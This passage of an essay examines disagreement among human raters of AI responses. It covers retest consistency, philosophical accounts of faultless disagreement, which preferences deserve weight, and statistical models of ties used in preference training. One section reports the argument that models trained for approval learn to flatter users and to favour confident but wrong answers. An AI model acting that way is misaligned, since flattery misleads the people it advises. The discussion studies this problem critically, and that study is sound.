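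Clearer questions won't always remove the disagreement. If both raters agree about speed and friendliness but still want to send different notes, they have different preferences about which quality matters more. A developer could end the dispute by telling everyone to put speed first, but this would replace the raters' priorities with the developer's. Zhang and colleagues found that some disagreement comes from unclear prompts. In those cases the user's request has several readings, and better instructions to raters can't recover what the user meant.

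Raters' understanding of a question can also change over time. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier ones at only 0.58 and 0.42, but with each other's new scores at 0.68. The new scores would be unlikely to agree this well if each rater had been guessing. The raters may have come to a more similar understanding of "subjective". If so, their first scores reflected an unclear scale as well as the texts.

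### Whether an unstable choice still carries a preference

Random utility models, such as the Bradley-Terry model, can account for unstable answers by treating a choice as a stable leaning plus a random part. A rater who picks note A over note B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent as a score gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that the same model doesn't distinguish weak preferences from non-attitudes, or from choices driven by wording or presentation order.

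The effect of guessing on the ranking depends on how people guess. If 100 people who toss a coin join the raters who split 60 to 40, the expected total is 110 to 90. This reduces the fitted score gap from about 0.41 to 0.20 but leaves the first response ahead. If the second response is longer and the newcomers instead choose it 70% of the time because length is easy to see, the expected total is 90 to 110. The second response then ranks first, even though none of the newcomers has a preference between the two.

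In some settings, people who are guessing favor one position over another. Wu recounts an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them gave position as a reason. Position seems to matter less when people compare AI responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read pairs of responses and found no tendency to choose the first or the second. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study chose the first response slightly more often than the second (43% against 37%), but they also gave it higher scores when they rated each response separately, so the first response was probably a little better.

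The weak-preference view predicts that raters' repeated choices will match more often than chance, and that raters will repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones. Testing this requires asking the same raters the same question again, which is rare. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, report whether an annotator gives the same answer at different times.

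*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest of preferences between AI responses. Participants compared two responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One response drew on stored information about them, such as their interests and recent experiences, and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

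| Strength of the original preference | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68% |

Coin tosses would have matched at most half the time, so the choices carried some information. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the predicted direction, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance. The slight preferences alone are consistent with guessing. The researchers tested their reward model on only the strong preferences. This is a sensible precaution, but it discards the pairs on which a weak-preference model would be most useful.

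Even the overall repeat rate of 68% could arise in two ways. People could choose their favored response 80% of the time on every pair (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or they could have fixed preferences on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64% (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). More repetition would hardly help to tell these apart. Over four rounds, people would give the same answer every time on 41% of pairs in the first case and 44% in the second. A "no preference" option would probably reveal more, if people are willing to use it.

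The study also can't show how much people persistently disagree, because each participant judged responses to personal queries and nobody else judged the same pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev's data allow a rough comparison. The same student's separate ratings and direct choice favored opposite responses on 12% of pairs, not far below the 14% and 19% for two different students. Much of the apparent conflict between students could therefore come from individual students being inconsistent, although the change of format between rounds may have caused some of that inconsistency.

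*Tracing How Annotators Think* also provides evidence of indecision, since raters who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with each other more often. People seem more consistent when they describe texts than when they choose between them. Raters for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. This is a small test of a different task, but it suggests carelessness doesn't explain all the instability in preferences.

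None of these retests isolates style. A direct test would use pairs of notes with the same content and length but different tone. It would show several people the same pairs twice, some days apart, with the order reversed the second time and "no preference" allowed as an answer. A rater who answered consistently might still be following a fixed habit, such as always picking the longer response when in doubt. The test also wouldn't settle whether a stable preference deserves weight.

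Adding retests to ordinary data collection need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. That is too few to judge individuals with confidence, since a rater who makes the same choice 70% of the time in the long run could easily score from 50% to 90% on 20 items. Together, the 500 repeats would give the group's average consistency to within about 4 percentage points.

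## When two raters can disagree and neither is wrong

A rater's consistent judgments can reflect a mistake as well as a preference. An American rater may mark down "the committee are meeting on Thursday" every time, thinking it has an agreement error, although it is ordinary British English. Consistent answers show that a rater has a settled view, but a developer still has to decide whether to give that view weight.

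Two raters have a legitimate difference if they disagree and neither has made a mistake of fact, reading or reasoning, or broken a norm that applies to both. Believing a wrong date in a response is a mistake of fact. Overlooking the user's request for a single paragraph is a mistake of reading, and inferring that an answer is accurate because it is long is a mistake of reasoning. The norms that apply to both raters come from the prompt, the instructions to raters and the conventions of the language the response uses.

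### Grammar, length and tone

Suppose the formal note C had included the sentence "I regrets that I am unable to attend." The rest of the note is in standard English, so this is an error, and a rater who calls the sentence correct is wrong. But a rater who notices the error and still ranks the note first may not be wrong, because raters can agree that a response contains an error and differ over how much it matters. The philosopher David Hume observed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that one reader insists on correctness while another forgives twenty defects for one fine stroke.

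Many people learned at school not to split infinitives, as in "to quickly reply," but current usage guides generally don't forbid it. A rater who rejects the phrase as ungrammatical is mistaken about English, while one who finds "to reply quickly" smoother is expressing a preference. If the user asks for text that follows a house style forbidding split infinitives, either rater would be wrong to ignore that rule.

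In African American English, "they be meeting on Thursdays" means they regularly meet on Thursdays. A rater who reads "be" as a mistake for "are" is wrong about the grammar and misses part of the meaning. A rater who knows the form is correct might still object to it in a reply to a user who writes in another variety of English and didn't ask for this one. That objection is about what suits the user, so it doesn't hold if the user asked for dialogue in African American English.

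If a user asks a casual question and gives no hint about length, one rater can prefer a 50-word answer and another a 350-word answer without either being wrong. Hume observed that some readers like concise writing and others like a copious style, and he called such preferences "innocent and unavoidable." A request for a quick answer would settle the disagreement in favor of the shorter one. The content might also settle it. If the last 300 words only repeat the first 50, a rater who chose the long answer for its extra information has misread it.

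The best tone for a reply depends partly on the reader. Suppose a student writes that she has failed her final exam for the second time and asks what to do. A blunt reply says, "You have one attempt left. Register by Friday and find a tutor." A gentle one says, "I'm so sorry. That's a hard result after all that work. You still have one attempt left, registration closes on Friday, and a tutor could really help." Some students would want only the plan and might find a machine's sympathy grating. Others would struggle to take in the plan until someone had acknowledged the news.

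Hume thought that a critic must judge a speech from the position of its audience, and that one who judges it from his own position is prejudiced. By that standard, a rater who likes bluntness should still choose the gentle reply if the student sounds distraught. If her message doesn't show how she feels, two raters can both follow Hume's advice but imagine different students, and so choose different replies. However, if the instructions ask which reply most students would prefer, a survey could find the answer, and one of the raters is wrong.

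### The argument that someone must be wrong

Many philosophers doubt that two people can contradict each other without either being mistaken. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2003) defines a faultless disagreement as one where one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He sets out a short argument that no such case exists. Call the raters Ana and Ben, and let p be the claim that the gentle reply is better than the blunt one.

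1. Ana believes p, and Ben believes not-p.
2. It is true that p if and only if p.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
4. Suppose p. Then not-p is not true, so Ben has made a mistake.
5. Suppose not-p. Then p is not true, so Ana has made a mistake.
6. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

The argument doesn't depend on what the disagreement is about, so it applies to disputes about tone as much as to disputes about dates. Kölbel himself rejects its conclusion. He thinks people are right to treat a dispute about whether sardines are tasty differently from one about how many people are in a room, where disagreement is a reason to count again.

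Realists accept the argument. On their view, one reply to the student really is better, and either Ana or Ben has missed this. Votes are then like readings from unreliable thermometers, and averaging more of them should get closer to the truth, provided the raters don't share a bias. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, points out an awkward consequence of this kind of view. People disagree so much about what is delicious or funny that if these qualities were wholly objective, most of us would have to be "taste-blind" or "humor-blind."

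A milder realism allows that Ana and Ben have both considered everything relevant and reasoned well, yet one of them still believes something false. Kölbel finds this puzzling because it is hard to see how a method could be flawless if it leads a fully informed person to a false belief. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that realism is compatible with faultless disagreement. Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, takes Schafer's main idea to be that both parties can be justified in their beliefs, and objects that this makes faultless disagreement far too common. One person can have good reasons to believe that a pint of milk costs 50p in a shop, and another that it costs 60p there, but no one would call the price a matter of taste.

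Contextualists reject the argument's first premise, that Ana and Ben contradict each other. Glanzberg (2018) argues that words like "tasty" and "fun" have a hidden parameter for whose experience is meant. If "better" works the same way, Ana may mean that the gentle reply is better for people like her, and Ben may mean that it is not better for people like him. Both claims can be true. Pooling raters' votes would then be a poll of the raters, and a 60 to 40 result would not estimate any further fact about the replies.

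Kölbel objects that the simplest version, on which people only report their own preferences, makes changes of mind hard to describe. Someone may believe on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, change her mind after studying the paintings on Tuesday, and say on Wednesday that her earlier belief was false. On this version it was true, because she did prefer Matisse on Monday. Ana would have the same problem if a month on a student helpline convinced her that she had been wrong about the gentle reply.

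Contextualism does suggest a useful precaution for collecting data, which is to tell raters whose experience counts. If the instructions ask which reply is better for the student who wrote the message, Ana and Ben do contradict each other, but someone could ask the student. If the instructions only say "better," each rater may have a different person in mind.

Relativists want to keep both the contradiction and the lack of fault. Lasersohn's *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* uses the example of roller coasters. If you say they are fun and I say they are not, I deny exactly what you assert, but each statement can be true relative to its own speaker. Kölbel replaces line 3 with a weaker rule, that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective. Ben is then at fault only if p is true from Ben's perspective, so the argument's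 conclusion no longer follows.

A developer reading the two votes needs to know from whose perspective to judge them. *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge* (Wright, 2016) describes a bystander who hears Tim call stewed rhubarb delicious and Paul deny it, and who wants to say that neither is mistaken. Kölbel's rule lets the bystander say this, since each man believes what is true from his own perspective. But for MacFarlane, in Baghramian and Coliva's *Relativism*, an assertion that licorice is tasty can be accurate as assessed from one context and inaccurate as assessed from another, and both parties can agree that if one of their assertions is accurate, the other is not. On this view, a developer who asks which vote is accurate must assess both from some standpoint, often the developer's own taste. The developer would need a different reason to keep both votes, such as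 fairness to the people who hold these preferences.

Expressivists respond to the argument differently, by saying that Ana's vote expresses an attitude and isn't true or false. This fits the act of clicking a button rather well. Kölbel replies that if such attitudes have no logical relations, Ana and Ben don't disagree at all, and if they can contradict each other, one can rewrite line 3 without the word "true" (if not-p, it is a mistake to judge that p) and make the same argument.

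Philosophers have not settled on any of these replies. Dugas worries that Kölbel's relativism explains disagreement no better than contextualism does, and *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that philosophers have cited the same cases both for and against contextualism, relativism and realism. A developer can use the definition of legitimate difference without choosing among these views, as long as "mistake of fact" doesn't include being wrong about which response is better. If it did, a strict realist would say that every disagreement between raters involves a mistake of fact, so none would count as legitimate. Under the narrower definition, a realist can agree that Ana and Ben both did their job properly and still believe that one response is better.

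### Some judges are better than others

Relativism also seems to excuse too much. Baker compares two disputes, one over whether Mozart was a better composer than Beethoven and one over whether "Three Blind Mice" is better than Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Under the simple relativist rule, a listener whose own taste favors the nursery rhyme is as blameless as someone who prefers Mozart. Most people would want to distinguish the two cases. A relativist could judge the listener by the taste she would have after refining it, but would then have to explain what makes a taste refined without assuming that some music is better for everyone.

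Hume accepted that beauty is a matter of feeling but denied that all tastes are equal. He thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal was like calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. He observed that people forget the idea that tastes are equal in such cases and accept it only when the works seem nearly equal. Raters' disputes often involve responses that seem nearly equal, since agreement tends to fall as responses get closer in quality. But two responses can look equally good to most people because they have missed a flaw in one.

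Hume illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good except for a hint of leather, and the other except for a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The kinsmen were already skilled tasters, and the key proved it to people who couldn't taste the difference.

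An expert rater can sometimes support a judgment by pointing to something in the response that the other rater can check. A pharmacist can point to a wrong dose in a fluent answer, a copy editor to a wrong verb, and a speaker of African American English to the meaning of "be." Hume lists five qualities of a true judge, most of which have an obvious counterpart in rating: good sense, delicacy (the ability to notice small qualities), practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He takes the joint verdict of such judges as the standard of taste. He argues that whether a particular person has these qualities is a question of fact, although people may argue about it at length.

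Expertise also helps raters judge tone, up to a point. A nurse who often gives bad news knows more than other raters about how people take it. But Hume allows for disagreements that are "entirely blameless on both sides," which come from differences in temperament or in the customs of an age or country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and more practice won't make readers of those ages agree. Two experienced nurses could likewise differ over the student because one is brisker.

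Baker turns this into an exact rule. A claim about artistic value is true if all ideal critics who have an opinion on it accept it, false if they all accept its negation, and otherwise neither. He rejects a looser rule that counts a claim as true if even one ideal critic accepts it, because a claim and its negation would then both be true whenever critics disagreed. Baker's rule still ranks Beethoven's Fifth above "Three Blind Mice", but leaves Mozart and Beethoven unranked if the critics split. To defend Ana and Ben against Kölbel's argument, one must also weaken line 3 so that believing a claim that is neither true nor false does not count as a mistake.

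Suppose ten well-qualified raters divide six to four over the blunt and gentle replies. On Baker's rule, the majority's expertise gives it no special authority, because that authority came from agreement among the critics. But real experts are not ideal, and one of the ten may have misread the student's message, so a developer could reasonably let them discuss the case before concluding that the split is blameless. In the summarization study described earlier, researchers agreed far more often on comparisons they had discussed. They may have shown each other flaws they had missed, or some may have given in.

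Experts can also agree because they share a prejudice. Editors with similar training could all prefer formal prose for this reason, and counting their votes wouldn't reveal it. Hume required critics to be free of prejudice, yet in the same essay he called the Qur'an a "wild and absurd performance."

Baker also acknowledges that views like his must explain why anyone else should defer, but he leaves that problem to others. For a novel, one could answer that good critics lead people to books they come to value. That answer is weaker for a note that its reader will glance at for five seconds. If the host finds note A curt, it won't help the sender much that an editor admires its concision.

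### Stable preferences that may not deserve weight

A rater may consistently choose the response that praises a user's business plan over the one that points out its flaw. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that people reward agreement more reliably than correction, especially when correction threatens their identity or earlier beliefs. Models trained for approval therefore learn to agree. Kazeev and Phan expect a similar problem when raters don't know the subject well and judge by fluency, confidence and length instead. Training then rewards a legal answer that sounds right over one that would hold up under expert review.

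The definition of legitimate difference already excludes many of these votes. A rater who chooses a polished legal answer because it seems accurate, when it relies on a repealed law, has made a factual mistake. A developer can test for this by giving the rater the missing information and asking again. If the rater drops the polished answer on hearing about the repeal, the disagreement was not one of Kölbel's clearest cases of faultless disagreement, in which neither person could learn anything that would give them a reason to change their mind.

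But some raters would keep their vote. One might say, "I know the plan has a hole, but I'd rather hear praise." This rater has no false belief to correct, so a developer who discounts the vote must appeal to a norm, for example that an assistant should not mislead the person it advises. Such a norm can still allow kindness. Kazeev and Phan let an assistant choose its framing, emphasis and order of information, as an honest clinician would, but not make things up. Under that rule, the assistant can give the student the gentle reply, which tells her that she has one attempt left, but it can't promise her plenty of attempts, even if the lie would keep her studying.

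Prejudice about dialect is the hardest case. A rater may learn that "they be meeting" is grammatical, understand what it means, and still mark it down out of contempt for the people who talk that way. Hume would disqualify this rater for prejudice. Harm is another reason to ignore the vote, since counting it hurts users who speak the dialect, while ignoring it takes almost nothing from the rater. But someone who merely thinks the form doesn't suit a formal letter could cast the same vote, and asking for reasons may not help, because few people admit to contempt. A developer could instead use prompts in which the user writes in the dialect and asks for a reply in it, so that the form plainly suits the request.

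Problems like these lead some critics to reject preference as the target of training. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, challenge four assumptions that they find across the field:

- People's behavior approximately maximizes the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents, including AI systems, maximize expected utility.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
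- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues against aligning AI with people's combined preferences, because these may not track what is valuable, good for people or morally acceptable. It proposes that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate and agree on those standards. It also criticizes current methods for confusing a judgment by a particular norm with an overall preference. A rater can believe that a good assistant would point out a flaw in a business plan and still enjoy reading praise more. The same rater can therefore give different answers to "Which reply would a good assistant send?" and "Which do you prefer?"

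Kazeev and Phan also reject preference as the target, but they think the deeper problem is that even coherent, locally accepted preferences often harm the societies that hold them. They distrust negotiation too, because people with bad values would take part in it. Instead, they propose fixed minimum standards. An assistant should be as competent as possible without violating accuracy, honesty or lawfulness, and developers should not relax these standards to please raters. Within these limits, they allow wide variation, with the assistant adapting its register, formality and rhetorical style to the user. They count direct versus indirect communication among the tradeoffs where no outside benchmark makes one side right, so on their view most disputes over tone are legitimate.

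Kazeev and Phan's floor works better against flattery and polished errors than against contempt for a dialect. A developer could train an assistant to avoid African American English everywhere without making it inaccurate, dishonest or unlawful. Calling the assistant less competent because it serves some users badly already assumes that those users' wishes count for more than the raters' distaste. People who set a floor can also write their own tastes into it. Kazeev and Phan list date formats among the conventions that an assistant should adapt to its user, but they make an exception for units of measure because imperial units are "an offense against science and common sense." They are presumably joking, but a developer could make a similar exception seriously.

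Overriding raters needs its own justification. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. He treats this as a governance problem that calls for lasting institutions where affected communities can contest a developer's decisions. A developer who drops a group's votes as prejudiced or ill-informed has decided whose judgment counts, and those raters normally have no way to appeal.

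Kazeev and Phan reply that the raters have no democratic mandate either, because their votes represent only the preferences that happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. They add that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They recommend publishing the floor with reasons and revising it openly as people challenge it. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that raw votes represent the public, but it doesn't give developers a mandate.

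How much justification a developer needs for discounting raters' votes should depend on what evidence the developer can point to. Anyone can look up the repealed law, and speakers of a dialect can explain how it harms them when an assistant treats their grammar as a mistake. A developer who discounts votes for long answers because short ones seem more elegant has no comparable evidence and is only adding another preference about length.

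## Ties, near-equal responses and sets of acceptable answers

In the example of the three notes, every rater puts all three in order, but real raters sometimes can't. A rater may think neither the brief note A nor the warm note B is better, and a form that only lets her choose one gives her no way to say so. Unlike disagreement between raters, this indecision occurs within one person.

A rater may call two notes a tie for any of three reasons, and a tie button records the same answer for all of them. The notes may be equally good to her. If one begins "I can't make Thursday's meeting" and the other "I can't make the meeting on Thursday," she sees the difference and doesn't care. The gap may be too small to notice, as when one note is slightly longer than she would like and the other is a word longer still. Or she may see large differences but be unable to weigh them against each other, as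 when one note saves the host time and the other is kinder.

### Small differences that add up

*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) rejects the assumption, usual in economics, that a person who has no preference between x and y, and none between y and z, has none between x and z. In Luce's example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. He is given 401 cups, starting at one cube and increasing by a hundredth of a cube each time, so that the last cup contains five. He can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, so he has no preference between neighbors. If the assumption held, he would have no preference between the first cup and the last, but he prefers the first.

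Luce's alternative, the semiorder, keeps a score for each option and adds a threshold:

x is preferred to y only if u(x) − u(y) > t

A rater may prefer one response to another only when their scores differ by more than some threshold. Suppose a rater likes short notes but notices length only when two notes differ by more than five words. Given notes of 27, 31 and 35 words, she has no preference between the first two or between the last two, but she prefers the 27-word note to the 35-word one. A developer who treated her ties as equality would put all three notes in one class and lose that preference.

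The same thing could happen over several versions of a model. If each version writes slightly longer answers than the last, raters who compare only neighboring versions may never object. They would notice the change if they compared the latest version with a much older one.

### Notes that are good in different ways

Some ties occur even when a person sees exactly how the options differ. Tan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better. They call a pair of options a "preferential gap" when a person neither prefers one nor finds the two equally good. They point out that a single number per option can't represent such gaps, and they cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

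The philosopher Ruth Chang is the best-known defender of the view that "better," "worse" and "equally good" don't cover every comparison. Her case begins with the small-improvement argument. Suppose a rater can't choose between A and B, and let B+ be B, the warm note, with one small improvement, the host's name in the greeting.

1. She judges neither A nor B to be better.
2. She judges B+ to be better than B.
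3. She still does not judge B+ to be better than A.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than B would also be better than A.
5. So A and B are not equally good.

If her judgments are right, none of the three usual relations holds. The notes might still be comparable in some fourth way, or they might not be comparable at all. Chang argues that they are comparable, and calls their relation "parity." Note A is clearly better than a terrible warm note, and one could improve that terrible note in small steps until it became B. Chang thinks that one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so A and B must be comparable. This argument is less secure than the small-improvement argument, because the coffee example shows how easily a claim that holds for each step can fail for the whole series.

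The small-improvement argument doesn't rule out an unnoticed gap either. Suppose the threshold is 1, and B scores 0, A scores 0.5 and B+ scores 1.2. The rater prefers B+ to B, because the gap is 1.2, but has no preference between A and B (a gap of 0.5) or between B+ and A (0.7). These are the judgments in Chang's argument, but here the notes differ only in their position on a single scale.

To rule this out, one can improve both notes. Let A+ be an even brisker version of A, and B+ an improved version of B. Suppose the rater prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but still can't choose between A+ and B, or between B+ and A. No scores with a fixed threshold t fit these answers, because the two preferences imply that the combined score of A+ and B+ exceeds that of A and B by more than 2t, while the two ties imply that it exceeds it by at most 2t. A rater who consistently answers this way is weighing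 different qualities, not failing to notice a difference.

Other philosophers, including John Broome, reply that such cases are only vague. "Better note" may be like "tall," which has borderline cases where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The rater's standard may not settle how much warmth makes up for ten extra words. A is better if she gives more weight to brevity, and B is better if she gives more weight to warmth. B+ is better than B under any sensible weighting, but whether it is better than A still depends on the weights. Vagueness therefore explains all her answers without a fourth relation.

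Chang answers that borderline cases of vague words feel different from hard choices. If two people can't decide whether a man is tall, they can agree on a cutoff and there is nothing left to discover. But someone who chooses between two careers by tossing a coin may still wonder which was better. This argument is more persuasive for careers than for notes that take five seconds to read. Developers don't have to settle the dispute, because the rater would give the same answers on either view, and a single score would imply more than those answers contain.

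As one remedy, Tan and colleagues suggest giving each option several scores. With separate scores for brevity and warmth, a model could record that A+ beats A on brevity and B+ beats B on warmth, while neither style beats the other on both. The model would then need another rule to decide which note to send.

### What happens when raters must choose

If a rating form has no tie option, a rater who finds two responses equal has to guess. If many such raters guess without bias, their votes split evenly and the fitted scores come out equal, which is correct. If their guesses favor the longer response or a particular position, the scores differ even though no rater sees a difference.

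When there is a real gap below the threshold, the result depends on whether the guesses carry any trace of it. If raters simply toss coins, the votes don't reveal the gap. If a faint impression tips some guesses, enough votes will bring it out, but this takes a great many. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates the number needed to detect a preference reliably:

number of votes ≈ 2.63 / (share choosing the favorite − 0.5)²

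If 56% of raters favor one of two responses, it takes about 730 votes to have a 90% chance of detecting that preference, using a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no preference. A near-even split among 25 raters, or even 200, is therefore weak evidence that two responses are equally good.

Forced choice distorts a ranking most when raters can't weigh the responses against each other. Suppose 100 raters split evenly between A and B, and evenly between A and B+, a slightly improved version of B, while 90 of them choose B+ over B. The Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce these votes, because the even splits would give all three responses the same score, but the 90 votes would require B+ to score 2.2 above B. The best fit places B+ about 0.58 above A and B about 0.58 below it. It predicts that 64% of raters would choose B+ over A, when only half did, and that 76% would choose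 B+ over B, when 90% did. A's place between B+ and B comes from the model's assumptions, since raters split evenly in both comparisons with A.

### Two models that allow for ties

Letting raters mark ties helps only if developers use the ties. The InstructGPT team dropped them, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the developers of Llama 3 as saying that they discarded pairs with similar responses. Yet statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to cover ties more than fifty years ago.

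Both of the best-known extensions use strengths, the exponentials of the scores. Write a and b for the strengths of notes A and B. Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 gives

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab / [(a + νb)(b + νa)]

Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge whose senses aren't sharp enough will call a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. This threshold is the logarithm of the parameter ν, and it makes their model similar to Luce's semiorder, but with random noise. If ν is 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

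Davidson's model of 1970 gives

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

Davidson's model, like the Rao-Kupper model, has a parameter that controls how common ties are, but on a different scale. Davidson's parameter is ν, and setting ν to 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. Davidson wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to stay at a/b, where a and b are the strengths of the two responses, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model. The Rao-Kupper model doesn't preserve this ratio.

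Suppose response A is twice as strong as response B, so a = 2 and b = 1. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and to 1 in Davidson's, which makes two equally strong responses tie half the time in both models. In the Rao-Kupper model, A wins with probability 2/(2 + 3) = 0.40, and the two tie with probability (8 × 2)/(5 × 7), or about 0.46. In Davidson's model, both probabilities have the denominator 2 + 1 + 2√2, or about 5.83, so A wins with probability 2/5.83, or about 0.34, and the two tie with probability 2√2/5.83, or about 0.49.

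| Model | A wins | B wins | Tie | A's share of the wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 67% | 33% | none | 67% |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 40% | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 34% | 17% | 49% | 67% |

The last column shows the result of dropping the ties and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the remaining comparisons. The fitted strengths are still correct if Davidson's model describes how raters produce ties. If Rao and Kupper's model does, A appears 2.8 times as strong as B when it is actually twice as strong.

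Firth and colleagues point out that when raters compare every pair of items equally often, Davidson's model ranks the items by total points, with two points for a win and one for a tie. This holds for any value of ν. They also extend the model to choices among three or more items. A rater shown all three notes could name a single best note, two joint winners or all three, which makes seven possible answers.

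Neither model distinguishes the reasons for a tie. In both, ties are most likely when two responses have the same strength, so frequent ties pull the fitted scores together. A rater who records a tie because she is torn between A's brevity and B's warmth has the same effect on the scores as one who sees no difference.

### Training with ties

Chen and colleagues tested whether ties are useful for direct preference optimization (DPO). They replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas. Training still widens the gap between the two responses' implied scores when a pair has a winner, but it moves the gap toward zero when the pair is tied.

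The experiments covered translation from Chinese and French into English and summaries of Reddit posts. The tied pairs were selected automatically, not declared by raters. For translation, a model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them against a reference translation. The highest and lowest scorers formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, a model was first trained with ordinary DPO, and the pair it separated least for each prompt was counted as tied.

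When the researchers added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, which has to treat one response as the winner, performance fell on all three tasks. This supports the usual practice of discarding tied pairs. But with either of the two tie models, training on the clear and tied pairs together gave about the same performance as ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and the resulting models stayed closer to the reference model from which training started.

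The experiments also show that discarding ties can make a model confident about preferences its data don't support. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs, the Chinese translation model overwhelmingly gave tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1, although the two translations in each pair had almost identical automatic scores. Chen and colleagues then used the models and the Rao-Kupper rule to classify new pairs as wins or ties. In the setting with the highest overall accuracy, the model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. The version trained on ties with the Rao-Kupper formula correctly classified 75% and 72%, respectively.

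A tie label doesn't teach the model to write both responses equally often, so keeping several answers in use is a separate training problem. Chen and colleagues show that if raters favor each response half the time, the ideal policy keeps the reference model's ratio of probabilities for the two. A model that wrote a brief note four times as often as a warm one before training would still do so afterwards.

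The experiments used automatic scores to define ties, so they cover responses of nearly equal quality by one measure. They don't show what would happen if the ties came from raters torn between brevity and warmth. The value of ν may also need adjusting, because human voters seem to call ties less often than Chen and colleagues assumed.

### Where ties occur

Lee counted ties in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two language models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes (votes for one side or the other), the median tie rate was 11.4%. It was 21.1% among pairs where the better model won at most 60% of the decisive votes. Across all the pairs, the correlation between tie rate and winning margin was −0.575, so ties were more common between closely matched models.

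These results compare pairs of models, and almost every vote concerns a different prompt, so an even result could mean that two models' responses are always similar or that each model clearly wins half the time. The higher tie rate among closely matched models suggests that similar responses partly explain their even results. But voters still typically picked a side about four times in five when comparing these models. If equally strong responses tied 21% of the time, Davidson's ν would be about 0.27 rather than 1, and Rao and Kupper's parameter would be about 1.5 rather than 3.

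Dropping ties makes the winner's lead look larger. Suppose 100 people vote, with 45 for one response, 25 for the other and 30 for a tie. Without the ties, the leader has 64% of the votes. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, the leader has 60%. Counting ties this way reduces the leader's margin over 50% by the tie rate, here 30% (from 14.3 percentage points to 10).

In Lee's data, the closest tenth of model pairs had margins below 13.3 points when ties were excluded and below 10.5 points when ties counted as half-votes. Detecting the smaller margin takes about 60% more votes. Counting ties as half-votes necessarily shrinks margins, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain because Lee's main results put the same margin without ties at 8.2 points. The larger margin correctly describes people who had a preference, but a developer who reads it as the share of all users who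 would be better off is ignoring everyone who saw no difference.

A tie also doesn't show whether the responses were good. BigCodeArena, a similar site for computer code that Lee also analyzed, lets voters choose "Both Bad" as well as "Tie." Lee dropped both answers, which is reasonable for finding a winner, but the difference matters to someone training an assistant because only "Both Bad" shows that the voter thought neither response was good.

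### Asking whether a response is acceptable

A developer can ask raters whether each note is good enough to send, instead of which note is better. A rater who can't weigh brevity against warmth can still answer, since she can accept both notes without comparing them. The acceptable set for a prompt contains every response that meets the stated standard, unranked.

Suppose each of the 100 invented raters accepts her top two notes and rejects the third. The 40 who rank them A, B, C accept A and B. The 35 who rank them B, C, A accept B and C, and the remaining 25 accept C and A.

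| Note | Raters who rank it first | Raters who accept it |
|---|---|---|
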